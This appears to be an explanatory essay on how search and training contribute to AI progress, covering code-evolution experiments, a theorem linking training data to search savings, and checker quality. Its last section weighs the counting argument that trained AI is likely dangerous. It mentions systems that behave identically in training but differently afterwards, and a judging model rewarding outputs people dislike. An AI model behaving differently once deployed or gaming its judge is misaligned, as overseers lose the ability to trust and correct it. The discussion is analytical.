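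Agrawal and colleagues also compared their system with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on the circle-packing problem. Their system reached a total radius of 2.63598 after 63 trials, which cost $3.18. OpenEvolve reached 2.6307 after 200 trials, which cost $6.85. The final results differ by only 0.2%, so the reduction in trials is the more important finding.

Their system could also work on several related problems together and reuse what it learned. This helped with the graphics-chip programs, because the same tricks speed up many of them. But in circle packing, the score fell from 2.636 with one problem to 2.597 with eleven, because knowing the best arrangement for one number of circles is little help in finding the best for another. Sharing helps only when the problems have structure in common, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead you to expect.

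The largest gain came from redesigning an agent that solves ARC-AGI puzzles, in which you infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The original agent was ten lines of code that called the model Gemini 3 Flash once per puzzle, and it solved 32.5% of the test puzzles. The final agent had over 300 lines and solved 89.5% with the same model. It writes a program for the rule, tests it on the example grids, and makes up to two attempts to repair it if it fails. So the model could already produce most of the right answers, provided the surrounding code tested them. The optimisation cost $144.70.

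### How training substitutes for search

Achille and Soatto worked out how much searching a given amount of learning saves. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of producing a particular 1,000-step solution. They show that a well-organised search takes on the order of

length of the solution ÷ probability that the model produces it,

which is a billion steps. If training raises the probability to one in a thousand, the search takes a million steps. The probability has gone up by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits, and the search has become faster by the same factor.

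This leads to their main theorem, that the speed-up from training, measured in bits, equals the information the training data contain about the solution. Each relevant bit a model learns halves the search time. A hint in the prompt works the same way.

Guessing part of the answer doesn't reduce the expected amount of search. Suppose the answer is a string of n binary digits, and you can only test complete strings. If you guess the first k digits at random and try every ending, each attempt takes 2^(n−k) steps, but only one attempt in 2ᵏ starts correctly, so you should still expect to take about 2ⁿ steps.

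The theorem doesn't say how much useful information a given amount of data contains. If a short program generated all the tasks a model will ever face, the data could never supply more bits than the length of that program, however many examples there were. Human text seems to be richer than that, since longer texts keep revealing facts that turn out to be useful elsewhere. Assuming that this continues according to a power law, Achille and Soatto derive

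bits saved = T^β − βT ÷ n^(1−β),

where T is the length of the solution, n is the amount of training text, and β is about 0.5 for ordinary language. Both lengths are in tokens.

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, a million tokens of training text save 95 bits, 100 million save 99.5, and ten billion save 99.95. The first hundredfold increase in data makes the search about 23 times faster, and the second only about 1.4 times. Achille and Soatto therefore recommend a number of training tokens roughly equal to the square of the solution's length, or 100 million in this case. They admit this is clearly too low for a model trained from scratch, partly because a model usually has to see a fact several times before it learns that the fact is useful.

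Conversely, each doubling of search time reduces what a model needs to have learned by one bit. With unlimited time, it would not need to have learned anything, because it could find the best chess move by searching the whole tree of moves. Achille and Soatto call a system that succeeds this way a *savant*. They warn that higher benchmark scores achieved with ever more search may reflect less and less insight, and they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

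All of this assumes a reliable checker. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as a good answer, which more searching cannot remove.

### Where more computing should help

If search around a model drives much of the recent progress, extra computing should help more on problems whose answers are easy to check. The table shows why, assuming that attempts are independent and that someone takes the first answer the checker accepts. The flawed checker accepts every right answer, but also 1% of the wrong ones.

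| Chance that one attempt is right | 100 attempts, perfect checker | 10,000 attempts, perfect checker | Unlimited attempts, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |

On the hardest problems, a checker that accepts 1% of bad answers makes the search useless, because correct answers are so rare that nearly everything it accepts is wrong. Harder problems therefore need better checkers as well as more attempts. Without any checker, picking an answer at random from 10,000 attempts is no better than making one attempt.

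Several recent results fit the prediction. The ARC-AGI agent improved so much because each puzzle comes with examples that a program can be tested on in moments. A computer can also time a graphics-chip program automatically. Claude's attack on HAWK is easier to check than its attack on AES and saved more bits, though cryptographers had also studied AES for much longer.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, consists of 68 open mathematics problems. One model solved two of them on a fixed budget, and reportedly five across attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total. More computing produced more solutions, but at an average of at least $44,000 each, and 63 problems remained open. The table suggests an explanation. Even a perfect checker can only confirm solutions that the model proposes. If the chance of proposing one ranges from one in ten per attempt on some problems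 to one in a trillion on others, each tenfold increase in attempts brings only a few more problems within reach.

Search can work with only a rough test if the options become easier to judge as it goes on. In chess, nobody can easily check that a move is best, yet tree search adds hundreds of Elo points. A sacrifice that looks dubious now may look obviously good three moves later. Many decisions in business or politics don't become easier to judge in this way, because you can't play them forward to see what happens.

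The drawings in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments are another awkward case, because no exact test exists for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. A second AI model rated the attempts instead, and five human judges all preferred the optimised pictures to the first attempts. This shows that an imperfect judge can be good enough to improve on a weak starting point, but not that ten times more searching would keep improving the pictures. At some point the search may start to find pictures that the judging model rates highly but people don't like.

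The second half of the prediction, that extra search helps less where answers are hard to check, therefore has less support than the first. Less training data or fewer researchers could also explain slow progress in these areas. A fair test would keep the model and the problems the same and vary only the quality of the checker. Agrawal and colleagues came close when they removed the diagnostics, but they kept an accurate score.

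### The counting argument

Some people also use search spaces to predict what kind of system training will produce. They reason that if nearly all possible systems have some trait, a trained system will probably have it too. This is called the *counting argument*, and its best-known use is to argue that AI is likely to be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that any claim about every mind that can be described in up to a trillion bits has "two to the trillionth power chances" to be false. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match people's, however developers train it.

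Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects that training doesn't draw systems at random. He compares the counting argument to the creationist argument that working proteins are far too rare to arise by chance. Evolution modifies existing proteins instead of assembling new ones from scratch. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so it is much easier to get one by modifying the other. Similarly, developers start from existing systems and from data full of information about people, and they change the system step by step.

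The objection is right that numbers alone don't justify the inference. Trained networks often do much better than chance on new questions, as the chess network did on puzzles it had never seen. Yet by the same counting as in the no-free-lunch theorems, a network trained on yes-or-no questions should do no better on new ones than a coin toss.

Yudkowsky's 2008 statement is correct if it means only that dangerous minds are possible. To make it a claim about probability, you have to weight each system by how likely training is to produce it, much as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* weights outcomes by a default distribution. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ harmful systems for every harmless one, but training makes each harmless system 2¹⁰¹⁰ times as likely as each harmful one. Then a harmless result is 1,024 times as likely as a harmful one. If training made each harmless system only 2⁹⁹⁰ times as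 likely, a harmful result would be 1,024 times as likely as a harmless one, even though the number of harmful systems hadn't changed.

Uneven sampling could therefore favour harmful systems as easily as harmless ones. Gyges thinks human data pushes training in a good direction, but he grants that careless developers could still cause a disaster. The risk is greatest where training gives no feedback. If two systems behave identically in every training situation and differently afterwards, they get the same score, so which one training produces depends on whatever else the method happens to favour. Leela's preference for safe moves, which nobody asked for, is a small example. It probably suited most of the positions the network learned from, but it overrode the right answer in thousands of puzzles where a sacrifice would have won.

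Gyges goes too far when he says the case for expecting disaster rests only on counting. Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception. The objection to counting doesn't apply to this argument, because it is evidence about what an actual search process did, though training may differ from evolution in ways that matter. Researchers can investigate such differences by training many systems under varied conditions and measuring how often a trait appears, including in situations the training never covered.
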